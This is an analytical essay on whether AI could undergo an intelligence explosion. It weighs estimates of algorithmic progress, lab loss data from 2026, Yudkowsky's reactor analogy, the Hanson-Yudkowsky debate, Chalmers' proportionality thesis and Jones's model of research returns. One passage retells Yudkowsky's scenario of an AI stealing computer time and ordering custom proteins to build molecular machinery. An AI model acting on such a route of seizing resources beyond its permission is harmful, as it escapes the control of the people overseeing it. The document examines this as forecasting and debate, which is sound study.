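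In this model, ability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if nobody used any more compute. Leading models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so software accounts for a little over half of that. But the estimate depends heavily on a. Estimating a from the Llama 2 models alone gives a fourfold gain a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold gain. The full range of uncertainty runs from one to fifty times a year.

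MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16 to 60 times a year for models released since 2023, based on the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Inefficient models are easy to improve on, so the higher figure may reflect how little compute a follower needs to catch up more than how fast the best methods are improving.

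### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates come from years when training compute was growing quickly, but in a software-driven intelligence explosion it would hardly grow. If much of programmers' work is adapting programs to bigger machines, software progress will slow when the machines stop getting bigger. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, raised this question for chess after a discussion with Shulman, and offered prizes of up to $10,000 for experiments that would answer it.

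A new training method might need a tenth of the compute of the old one in a small training run, and a hundredth in a run a thousand times larger. Suppose developers' budgets then grow a thousandfold over a few years, and nobody makes another software improvement. Anyone who compares the best models with the old method will find that software efficiency has risen from 10 to 100 times the old level, and may conclude that research is going well. If budgets had not grown, efficiency would have stayed at 10 times the old level.

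Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings together gave a factor of 21.7 over an older design, but the actual combined saving was a factor of 7.9. Even after adding estimates from other work for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and a design that activates only part of the model at a time, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, compared with the supposed 22,000-fold.

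Gundlach and colleagues found most of the rest in a change of design. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time. It was replaced by the transformer, which can process a whole passage at once. When the researchers trained both at several sizes, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that an early transformer would have a 352-fold advantage over an LSTM. In 2022, a correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data added another factor of 3.7, which also grew with scale. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured in logarithms.

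By this account, someone who trained small models throughout the decade gained only about a factor of 20 from better algorithms, while hardware improved by a factor of 32. Developers with the largest budgets gained a factor of thousands from better algorithms. The paper also describes an extreme case, a series of modern transformers that are identical except that each is trained with more compute than the last. Their measured efficiency grows by 63 percent a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all when it is a slightly simpler transformer.

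The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the 2023 figure depends on the trend continuing to training runs about a million times larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed a factor of only about seven to the transformer, or 20 percent of the total gain. The work also stops at 2023 and counts only arithmetic operations, so it leaves out methods that let the same chips finish sooner.

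Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, held compute fixed and trained models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data saved a factor of 12 in compute, and better model designs saved a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44, or 1.9 times a year. These models were also small, trained with about a thousandth of the 2023 training budget that Gundlach and colleagues used. Patel and Han thought that larger models might benefit less from carefully chosen data, because they have room to learn from almost anything. They also argued that the main achievement of model research was making bigger training runs possible by fixing what breaks as models grow.

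The table shows how long each rate would take to make software a thousand times more efficient, if it continued.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Satisfiability programs, fixed hardware | 1.05 to 1.15 times | 49 to 142 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, small fixed compute | 1.35 times | 23 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, fixed accuracy | 1.7 times | 13 |
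| Patel and Han | Language models, fixed compute | 1.9 times | 11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, growing compute | 2.1 times | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, growing compute | 6 times | 4 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, growing compute | 16 to 60 times | 1.7 to 2.5 |

The lower rates come from the studies that held compute fixed, but those studies also used small models and mostly older methods, so fixed compute may not fully explain the difference. All of the rates come from research that people did at human speed.

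Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that these algorithms can inflate estimates of software progress but expects the effect to be small. AI companies probably compare their latest methods with their own from a few months earlier, not with an LSTM, and compute doesn't grow enough in a few months to inflate the result much. An explosion would also begin on the largest machines in the world, where methods that need scale already work well. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

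### What the laboratories published in late 2026

OpenAI released some data of its own that November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

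In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026. On a logarithmic scale, it fell by about 0.022 a year until then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. We would expect such a change if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but also if OpenAI had simply started using much more compute.

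A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argued for a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. According to gw, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, then train several larger models in quick succession on hardware that had become available in the meantime. If gw is right, the bend is a small hardware overhang that came from ordinary human research and bigger training runs. The loss record alone can't show whether gw is right, because it doesn't separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute.

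Pretraining loss also misses a good deal of software progress. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among models anyone can download, ability at a given loss rises about half as fast as the overall ability of the best models. Some of this progress requires more compute, however. Reinforcement learning uses compute, and reasoning models cost more to run because they write out long chains of thought before they answer.

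Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed more than compute to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the world's most capable when they came out, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning, though another user replied there that the very largest models probably used more.

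This is the best evidence so far that software can greatly improve AI without much larger training runs. But Anthropic's spending on compute grew very quickly over the same years, so its total hardware was not fixed. Some of the new hardware served customers, and some ran the experiments that produced the better algorithms. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

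## How an AI's gains could be reinvested in making it smarter

Until very recently, nearly all gains in AI software came from human researchers, whose discoveries improved their programs but not their own brains. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky asks what happens when an AI does the research that improves it. The answer depends on how much the AI gains from each round of this cognitive reinvestment, and on whether it can use those gains to improve itself again.

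Repeated reinvestment matters more than the first gain. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. Total earnings after t years are now $100,500t instead of $100,000t, so they still grow linearly. If the friend instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, the holding grows exponentially, by 4 percent a year. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, can be like the single bond. It can rewrite itself to run faster, but repeating the process brings no further gain.

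Yudkowsky also thought the feedback loop in chip design was weak. Intel's engineers used computers to design new ones, but he guessed that using machines ten years older or newer would have changed the 18-month doubling time of Moore's law by only a month or so, because computing power was not what limited their progress. Hanson pointed out that Jed Harris, a chip expert in the discussion, seemed to disagree.

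### Fermi's pile

The number k comes from the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started on 2 December 1942 in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split more atoms. In Yudkowsky's account, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Adding uranium bricks to the pile raised k because a neutron had more atoms to hit before it escaped. Cadmium lowered k by absorbing neutrons.

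When k is below 1, a single neutron leads to k more, then k², then k³, for a total of 1/(1 − k). That is 2 neutrons if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. So each time Fermi's team pulled a cadmium rod out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new height. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

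By then k was 1.0006. At 0.06 percent a round, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds, so the speed of the reaction depended on how long a round lasted. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out the moment an atom splits, but about 0.6 percent come out later, as the fragments break down. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away, so it could not grow until they came out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

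Knowing k is therefore of little use in predicting how fast an AI will improve unless we also know how long each round of improvement takes. In two projects, each round might yield 10 percent more improvement than the last, but if one project needs a new chip factory for every round and the other only needs to change its code, the second will finish hundreds of rounds before the first finishes one. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt supercritical" when k is well above 1 and the rounds are short.

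He did not intend the pile as an argument by analogy. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate beforehand that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody understands thinking well enough to make such a calculation for an AI. In the pile, k also stayed the same however many neutrons there were, whereas an AI's hundredth improvement might lead to far fewer new ones than its first. Most of the argument about k is over whether it would fall as the AI improved.

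### Three possible values

Yudkowsky describes three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many problems in computer science require searching through a number of possibilities that grows exponentially, so each equal gain takes more computing than the last, as happened in chess. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself then gains only log(w), and if it reinvests that gain, it has log(w + log(w)). If w is a million, the first round yields 13.8 (using the natural logarithm) and the second adds only about 0.00001, so the process is over after one round. In this case, somebody might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve only slightly more than one. Producing people would be cheaper than building such machines, and Intel would stop building factories because nobody gained much from faster chips.

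In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. The economy consists of billions of intelligent agents who reinvest what they produce, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades without exploding. In this scenario, no single AI would contribute more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science. Growth would speed up gradually across the economy as AIs became cheaper and did more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson, who expected the economy to eventually double every month to every year, compared with about every fifteen years now.

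In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the rounds are short. People invented farming, science and computers, but they could never use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing time on other computers. In Yudkowsky's scenario, by the time these quick gains ran out, the AI would be clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It would email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and use the proteins to build molecular machines and then much faster processors. DeepMind's program AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein structures, but no molecular factories have followed, so that ability alone is evidently a poor sign that an AI can do without ordinary industry.

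### Researchers who run on their own chips

One chart of future computing power showed a $1,000 computer equalling one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same steady trend. Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why chips would keep improving at the pace of human engineers when far more powerful minds were available to design them. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of those minds.

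Yudkowsky thought chip speeds should double in less and less time once AIs do the research. Suppose researchers take 18 months to double the speed of chips, and the researchers are programs that run on those chips. The next doubling takes another 18 months of their thinking, but they now think twice as fast, so it takes only nine calendar months. The one after that takes four and a half.

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

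After three years, the speed is infinite. The same idea can also take the form of an equation. Let T be the time the researchers have experienced and t the time on the calendar. In suitable units the speed of the chips is e^T, and because the researchers run on the chips, T advances at that speed:

dT/dt = e^T

The solution is T = −ln(c − t), where c is a constant. Chip speed is therefore 1/(c − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches c. This is hyperbolic growth, with φ = 2 in Sandberg's equation.

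The equation reaches infinity sooner than the sum does because the researchers benefit from every small improvement immediately, instead of waiting for a full doubling before they move to new chips. If chips start out improving at a rate that would double their speed every 18 months, c is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, and even the first doubling takes only 13 months. Real chips would hit physical limits long before either date, so neither is a forecast.

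Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this process a "speed explosion" and traces it to Solomonoff's 1985 paper and a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion because a faster mind is not necessarily more intelligent, and either explosion could happen without the other. But the two would work well together. If each generation of researchers needed two years of its own time to build a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years.

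By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to matter much. The speed at which chips carry out successive steps had hardly risen since 2004, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than speed, since humans don't dominate the planet by having the fastest neurons. He kept the calculation as an easy example of what he calls "folding in". People improved chips at a steady pace, so researchers who themselves speed up as chips improve should make progress at an accelerating rate. Progress would fail to accelerate only if chips became much harder to improve just as AIs took over the research, which would be an odd coincidence.

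However, as Yudkowsky himself notes, Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation of chips. The difficulty of improving chips may have been rising steeply all along, with hiring rising to match, in which case no coincidence is needed. Yudkowsky replies that computing power doubled faster than the investment did. That makes acceleration plausible, but the 36-month sum still leaves out the growing workforce.

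### Code before factories

An AI trying to improve as fast as possible would have little reason to wait for new chips. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold after a year with one that returns 1.001-fold after an hour. If the AI can reinvest every hour, the second investment compounds 8,760 times in a year and returns about 6,300-fold.

| Time | Gain at 0.1 percent an hour | Gain from the yearly investment |
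|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.02-fold | none yet |
| 1 week | 1.18-fold | none yet |
| 1 month | 2.1-fold | none yet |
| 6 months | 80-fold | none yet |
| 1 year | 6,300-fold | 100-fold |

Changes to code might produce gains within hours, while a chip factory takes years. Renting more computers falls between the two, and as in Shulman's equation, it makes each later improvement in the code more valuable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an innovation that costs a company $1 million and improves everything by 1 percent. It would be a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million but an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion. An AI design with k below 1 might therefore pass 1 just because somebody ran it on far more hardware, as a nuclear pile does when people add identical bricks.

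A rate of 0.1 percent an hour is only about five times as fast as the field has been improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that software efficiency among leading models rises sixfold a year, or about 0.02 percent an hour. Sustaining the faster rate for a year would be harder, because the AI would have to find 8,760 hourly improvements in a row. If they ran out after 1,000 hours, the total gain would be only 2.7-fold, and the factory would have been the better investment. Yudkowsky accepts that changes to code would eventually reach a ceiling. The comparison is a good reason for an AI to start with code, but it can't be used to work out how much the AI would gain before reaching that ceiling.

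### What evolution suggests

Much of Yudkowsky's evidence for a high k comes from human evolution. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains by trial and error. If brains had become much harder to improve as they got better, this process should have slowed sharply. But on Yudkowsky's rough dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If blind selection made steady progress, he argues, researchers who become cleverer as they go should make accelerating progress.

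Three names from the fossil record do not mark equal steps in intelligence. Yudkowsky admits that the progress is hard to quantify and relies on brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires, which look to him like evidence of steady or slightly accelerating change. He also argues that if returns had fallen sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with us while we struggled with the hard later stages. That has happened with poison, which millions of species have without any of them getting far ahead of the others, but only one species has a technological civilisation.

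A more serious difficulty is that selection for better brains probably grew stronger as our ancestors came to depend on them more. Stronger selection could have kept progress steady even if each improvement was harder to make than the last. Yudkowsky answers with two results from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and if it does, spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 100,000, that means a 6 percent chance and 768 generations. If the advantage had fallen to 0.3 percent, the chance would have been 0.6 percent and the time nearly 7,700 generations. So the benefit of each improvement can't have shrunk very much, or human evolution would have nearly stopped.

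But this result concerns reproductive success, and Yudkowsky concedes that the link to intelligence is loose. If our ancestors all competed for the cleverest mate, someone only slightly cleverer might have had many more children. An AI that is slightly better at designing AI doesn't get this disproportionate reward.

There is also a selection effect, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study the question. Yudkowsky explains it with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which usually takes longer than five hours. The few who get lucky and open all five will, on average, have spent about as long on a ten-hour lock as on a hundred-hour one, so their times don't show which lock was harder. In the same way, very hard steps in evolution should be spaced roughly evenly across the whole history of life on Earth. The last few million years are too short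 a period to be likely to contain one, so Yudkowsky thinks the path from ape to human was about as easy as it looks.

### Four times the brain

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks this growth is evidence that most of the difference between the two species is probably in how their brains work. If size had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, since the size of an organ can change quickly.

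On his account, the growth does show that better wiring made extra brain worth having. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows the same thinking on 19 percent. If more thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and save the energy, but brains grew instead. This is similar to what economists call the Jevons paradox, in which people may buy so much more light when lamps become more efficient that they spend more on lighting than before.

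The fourfold figure rules out the version of the fizzle argument in which every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, because our ancestors became human without a hundredfold increase. AI has looked less efficient in its use of hardware. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to recent models, each equal step in ability requires multiplying training compute by the same factor if the software stays the same, which is close to what the fizzle argument assumes.

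Brain size also corresponds to the hardware that runs a finished program, so it shouldn't be compared with training, which is the search for that program. Yudkowsky mentions an estimate that natural selection went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before it arrived at humans, which would mean that evolution's search was very large.

Yudkowsky expects engineers to have an easier time than evolution because they can plan. Natural selection has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is useless, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel. He would therefore have been astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI with the mind of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. Developers have not tested this expectation, because they took a different route. Language models learned from what people had already written, and they could write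 essays before anyone had built a machine with the all-round abilities of a mouse. The intervals between steps in the fossil record are therefore a weak guide to the intervals between advances in language models.

### Room above the human level

Human minds also seem far from the best possible. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. People play chess with visual systems that evolved for spotting predators, and program computers with brains that evolved for outwitting other people. Since human intelligence is so makeshift, Yudkowsky sees no reason why intelligence should suddenly become harder to improve just past the human level.

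Hanson did not see how visible flaws could show that returns stay high. Yudkowsky replied that correcting the flaws would itself take an AI past the human level. He thought the thinking part of science could go at least a thousand times faster, because scientists spend so much of their time on false leads, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom. Hanson answered that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He argued that evolution's limits as a designer might mean that better designs exist, but did not show how easy it would be to find many of them quickly. He also thought that much of a mind's power might come from what it has learned, and less from its design.

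I find Hanson's objection persuasive about k. A large gap between human minds and the best possible minds means that self-improvement could continue for a long time before reaching a limit, but the size of the gap doesn't determine how much each improvement would help with the next.

Yudkowsky expected self-improving AIs to fall into two groups, with few in between. Those not clever enough to improve themselves much would stall, and the rest would keep accelerating. The threshold might be well below Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses everyone at everything, since an AI only has to be good at designing AI. His middle guess put it far above a program that only optimises code, but well below a fast, highly parallel von Neumann. The AI systems of 2026 do a growing share of AI research under human supervision, so they already help to build their successors but have not started accelerating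 on their own. Yudkowsky's division applies to AIs without outside help, so these systems don't refute it, but they make the range between his two groups more important than he expected.

### Did humans use up the big gains?

Humans have reached the Moon partly because we have better brains than chimpanzees, but there are also far more of us, and we can talk. A chimpanzee's discoveries mostly die with it, while people pass theirs on and build on them. Perhaps most of our advantage came from crossing a threshold, when our ancestors began to accumulate knowledge. If so, an AI that learned from us would already be past that threshold, and a better brain would not bring it a comparable gain.

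Yudkowsky argues both sides of this objection. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not learn linear algebra in a million years, so communication can't be the whole explanation. Humans may also have only just crossed the threshold for communication, since they explain things slowly in words, while AIs could copy skills and whole minds exactly. But the first step could still have been the most valuable. Suppose progress depends on how much thinking a group can combine. A thousand people who share 1 percent of their thoughts could then outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand who share everything might not outdo a hundred million who share 1 percent. Yudkowsky counters that the printing press arrived long after speech and writing, yet the gains that followed it seem to have been larger.

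Generality is the other candidate for a one-time gain. Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees can't, such as the number thirty-seven. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no mind can be more general than that. The theorem is based on a real idea from computer science, that one sufficiently flexible computer can simulate any other. Yudkowsky finds this argument weaker than the one from communication. A person who can't understand linear algebra could, with enough paper and patience, simulate von Neumann by hand and still not understand it.

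His broader reply is that every gain happens only once. Nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but people have kept inventing other things. He accepts that our ancestors crossed thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species has crossed all of them. Humans can't expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own code or carry out a billion steps of reasoning without a mistake.

AIs already have one of the advantages in Yudkowsky's argument, because a developer can copy a trained model exactly, with everything it has learned. But the objection still weakens his argument somewhat. If much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees came from language and numbers, we can learn less from it about the value of a better brain, and there is no other gap of that size to measure. Yudkowsky acknowledges that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

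### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers set out Good's argument as a proof by induction. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than any human, and let AI₀ be its creator. AI₁ is δ times as intelligent as AI₀, where δ is greater than 1. If a system δ times as intelligent as its creator can always make a successor δ times as intelligent as itself, there will be an AI₂, an AI₃ and so on, until one of them is far more intelligent than any human. The argument depends on this assumption, called the proportionality thesis, which Good had not defended.

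The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. If δ is 1.1 and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, that takes 49 generations. The thesis can also be about a specific ability rather than intelligence in general. That ability must amplify itself, as programming skill might if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. Other abilities that we care about, such as skill in science or war, must also improve along with it, because an explosion in programming skill alone would matter much less.

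Chalmers lists three ways for the thesis to fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to our own level. Humans might be unable to make anything smarter than themselves. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each increase would then be half the size of the one before, as a k of 0.5 would produce, and all of them together would come to only about 21 percent.

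Of these, Chalmers takes diminishing returns most seriously. He replies that a 10 percent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to an even larger increase in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing, who was only relatively slightly better at designing things than the average person, yet designed a computer. The example is weak support for a general law, because Turing built on the work of many other people and because it compares what two people achieved, not how intelligent their creations were. Chalmers adds that even a limited rise in intelligence would have some of the same effects if it came with a large rise in speed.

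Chalmers also notices that the thesis depends on how intelligence is measured. If it holds on one scale, it will fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. The sequence 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 grows tenfold at each step, but its logarithms, 1, 2, 3 and 4, rise by only one. He therefore asks for a scale that fits our ordinary idea of intelligence reasonably well, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

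Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't make a small lead grow. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last and takes the same time to build, intelligence grows only exponentially, and a rival improving at the same rate stays the same proportion behind.

### Trends or causes?

Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about method. Hanson distrusted new theoretical concepts that nobody had tested on familiar cases. He preferred to start from the record of growth, where he saw long steady periods and a few sudden accelerations, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If AI is the next of these, the record gives a rough idea of how much faster the economy will grow. In one version of the estimate, the economy would double in a week to a month.

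There is good evidence for this approach in ordinary planning. As Yudkowsky describes the research, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining this year's shopping in detail. Psychologists call this comparison with past cases the "outside view". Yudkowsky accepts it for Christmas shopping, which is much the same every year. He doubts that it works for something that differs more from the past cases than they differ from one another.

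Yudkowsky argues that Moore's law may not hold once AIs do the research, because it describes progress made by human brains. He modeled this argument on the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of forecasts. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, but their data came from a period when the US central bank was trying to keep inflation down. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship shifted. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine researchers who think a million times faster and live through a year in 31 seconds. Almost nobody would expect them to need another 18 months to double the speed of a chip.

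The outside view also requires choosing past cases, and people choose differently. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true.

Hanson tried to hold Yudkowsky's ideas to the same standard. Yudkowsky had argued that history speeds up most when something changes the process that produces improvements, as sex did for evolution and science did for culture. Hanson took this to mean that the arrival of humans should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three increases seemed about equal. Yudkowsky said he had been describing how fast useful information accumulates, which may not show up in population or grain production. Hanson replied that he could not imagine being confident in concepts that weren't connected to some data.

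He was also unimpressed by the mathematics. A modeller who picks two things that speed each other up and ignores everything else, including diminishing returns, can easily get growth to infinity. In real economies dozens of factors affect one another, and together they usually produce ordinary exponential growth.

Yudkowsky conceded that his model "only made vague qualitative predictions", and he did not think he had enough data for figures like Hanson's doubling times. But he argued that faster, larger and better-designed brains would all increase growth, so a forecast that left them out would be too low. Hanson replied to a draft of the report that he had never considered such effects negligible, and that every model has to leave out something important.

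I think Yudkowsky is probably right that a trend set by human researchers is unlikely to continue once AI replaces them. The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in 2026 may be an early example. A forecast from earlier years would have missed their sudden improvement, though the improvement may have had an ordinary cause. But progress could beat the trend without being nearly fast enough for a seven-day lead to decide everything. That would require k to be far above 1 and rounds to last only hours or days, and a qualitative argument can't establish either number.

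Yudkowsky proposed making the argument more exact. Each side would write down curves relating total research investment to total results, then discard any combination that conflicts with history. The remaining combinations would show what to expect from an AI that improves itself. With such a model, he expected to answer a few yes-or-no questions at most, not to calculate the precise speed of an intelligence explosion.

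## Whether research gets harder faster than researchers multiply

Economists already had a curve of the kind Yudkowsky wanted. In 1995 Charles Jones published an equation for how research raises an economy's productivity, and in the 2020s several researchers applied it to AI software. Instead of k, they use r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Researchers can estimate r from records of past work, though so far only roughly.

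### Ideas become harder to find

Jones allowed for the possibility that each discovery makes the next one harder. In 2020 he and the economists Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this by comparing progress in several fields with the research that went into it. They found that steady progress had needed ever more research. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho use the same data to calculate that US productivity rose by 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research rose by 5.15 percent a year. At those rates, productivity multiplied by about two and a half over the period and research by almost thirty.

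In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes the growing difficulty of research part of a philosophical case against the intelligence explosion. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by putting vastly more labour and money into research, even as the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold.

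Thorstad thinks the scarcity of ideas comes from the problem itself and would affect any researcher, including an AI. Any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first. He grants that AI researchers would benefit from holding far more knowledge than a person can. But even a slight decline in productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement and slow the growth of intelligence.

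That last step leaves out how many researchers there would be. Each researcher makes fewer discoveries as the easier ones run out, but the total rate of discovery can still rise if those discoveries increase the number of researchers quickly enough.

### The condition for speeding up

Jones's equation combines the two effects:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The simplest measure of A is efficiency, so that A doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of a given AI. R is the amount of research at the time, and δ (delta) is a constant.

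The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, progress is only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate a fixed-size team achieves falls by about 30 percent each time A doubles.

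When people do the research, R depends on hiring. When AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. We can therefore write R = cA, where c is another constant. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

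The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of software doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The result is Sandberg's equation with φ = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1 and exponential if r is exactly 1.

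If λ is 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r). The table applies this formula to published estimates of r for chess (0.83), computer vision (1.26) and language models (1.89), and assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Growth rate after one doubling | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.87 times the original | 0.24 times | 10.3 years |
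| 1 | unchanged | unchanged | 5 years |
| 1.26 | 1.15 times | 4.2 times | 2.9 years |
| 1.89 | 1.39 times | 26 times | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient, so even an r below 1 allows a great deal of progress, though it comes more and more slowly.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that this is strictly a model of an efficiency explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on its own intelligence whenever that was more productive.

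### What the record of chips implies

r is easiest to estimate from a period when research and its results both grew steadily. Progress stays steady only if the extra research exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and in that case r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. For the US economy this gives 1.41/5.15, or 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors got about 0.32 by a slightly different method.

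The value of r for chips is very different, about 5. Over the 43 years in Thorstad's example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Chips are one of the best-known cases of ideas getting harder to find, yet they would easily meet the condition for an explosion if they could do their own research and nobody had to build factories.

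In Yudkowsky's sum, researchers who run on their own chips reach infinite speed after 36 months, but the sum leaves out the growing workforce. We can include it using the same figures. If each doubling makes the next one harder at the historical rate, the researchers reach infinite speed after about 42 months.

Falling research productivity therefore only shows that β is above 0. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an intelligence explosion already allow for this. For diminishing returns to prevent an explosion, β would have to be larger than λ, and his examples don't establish that for AI.

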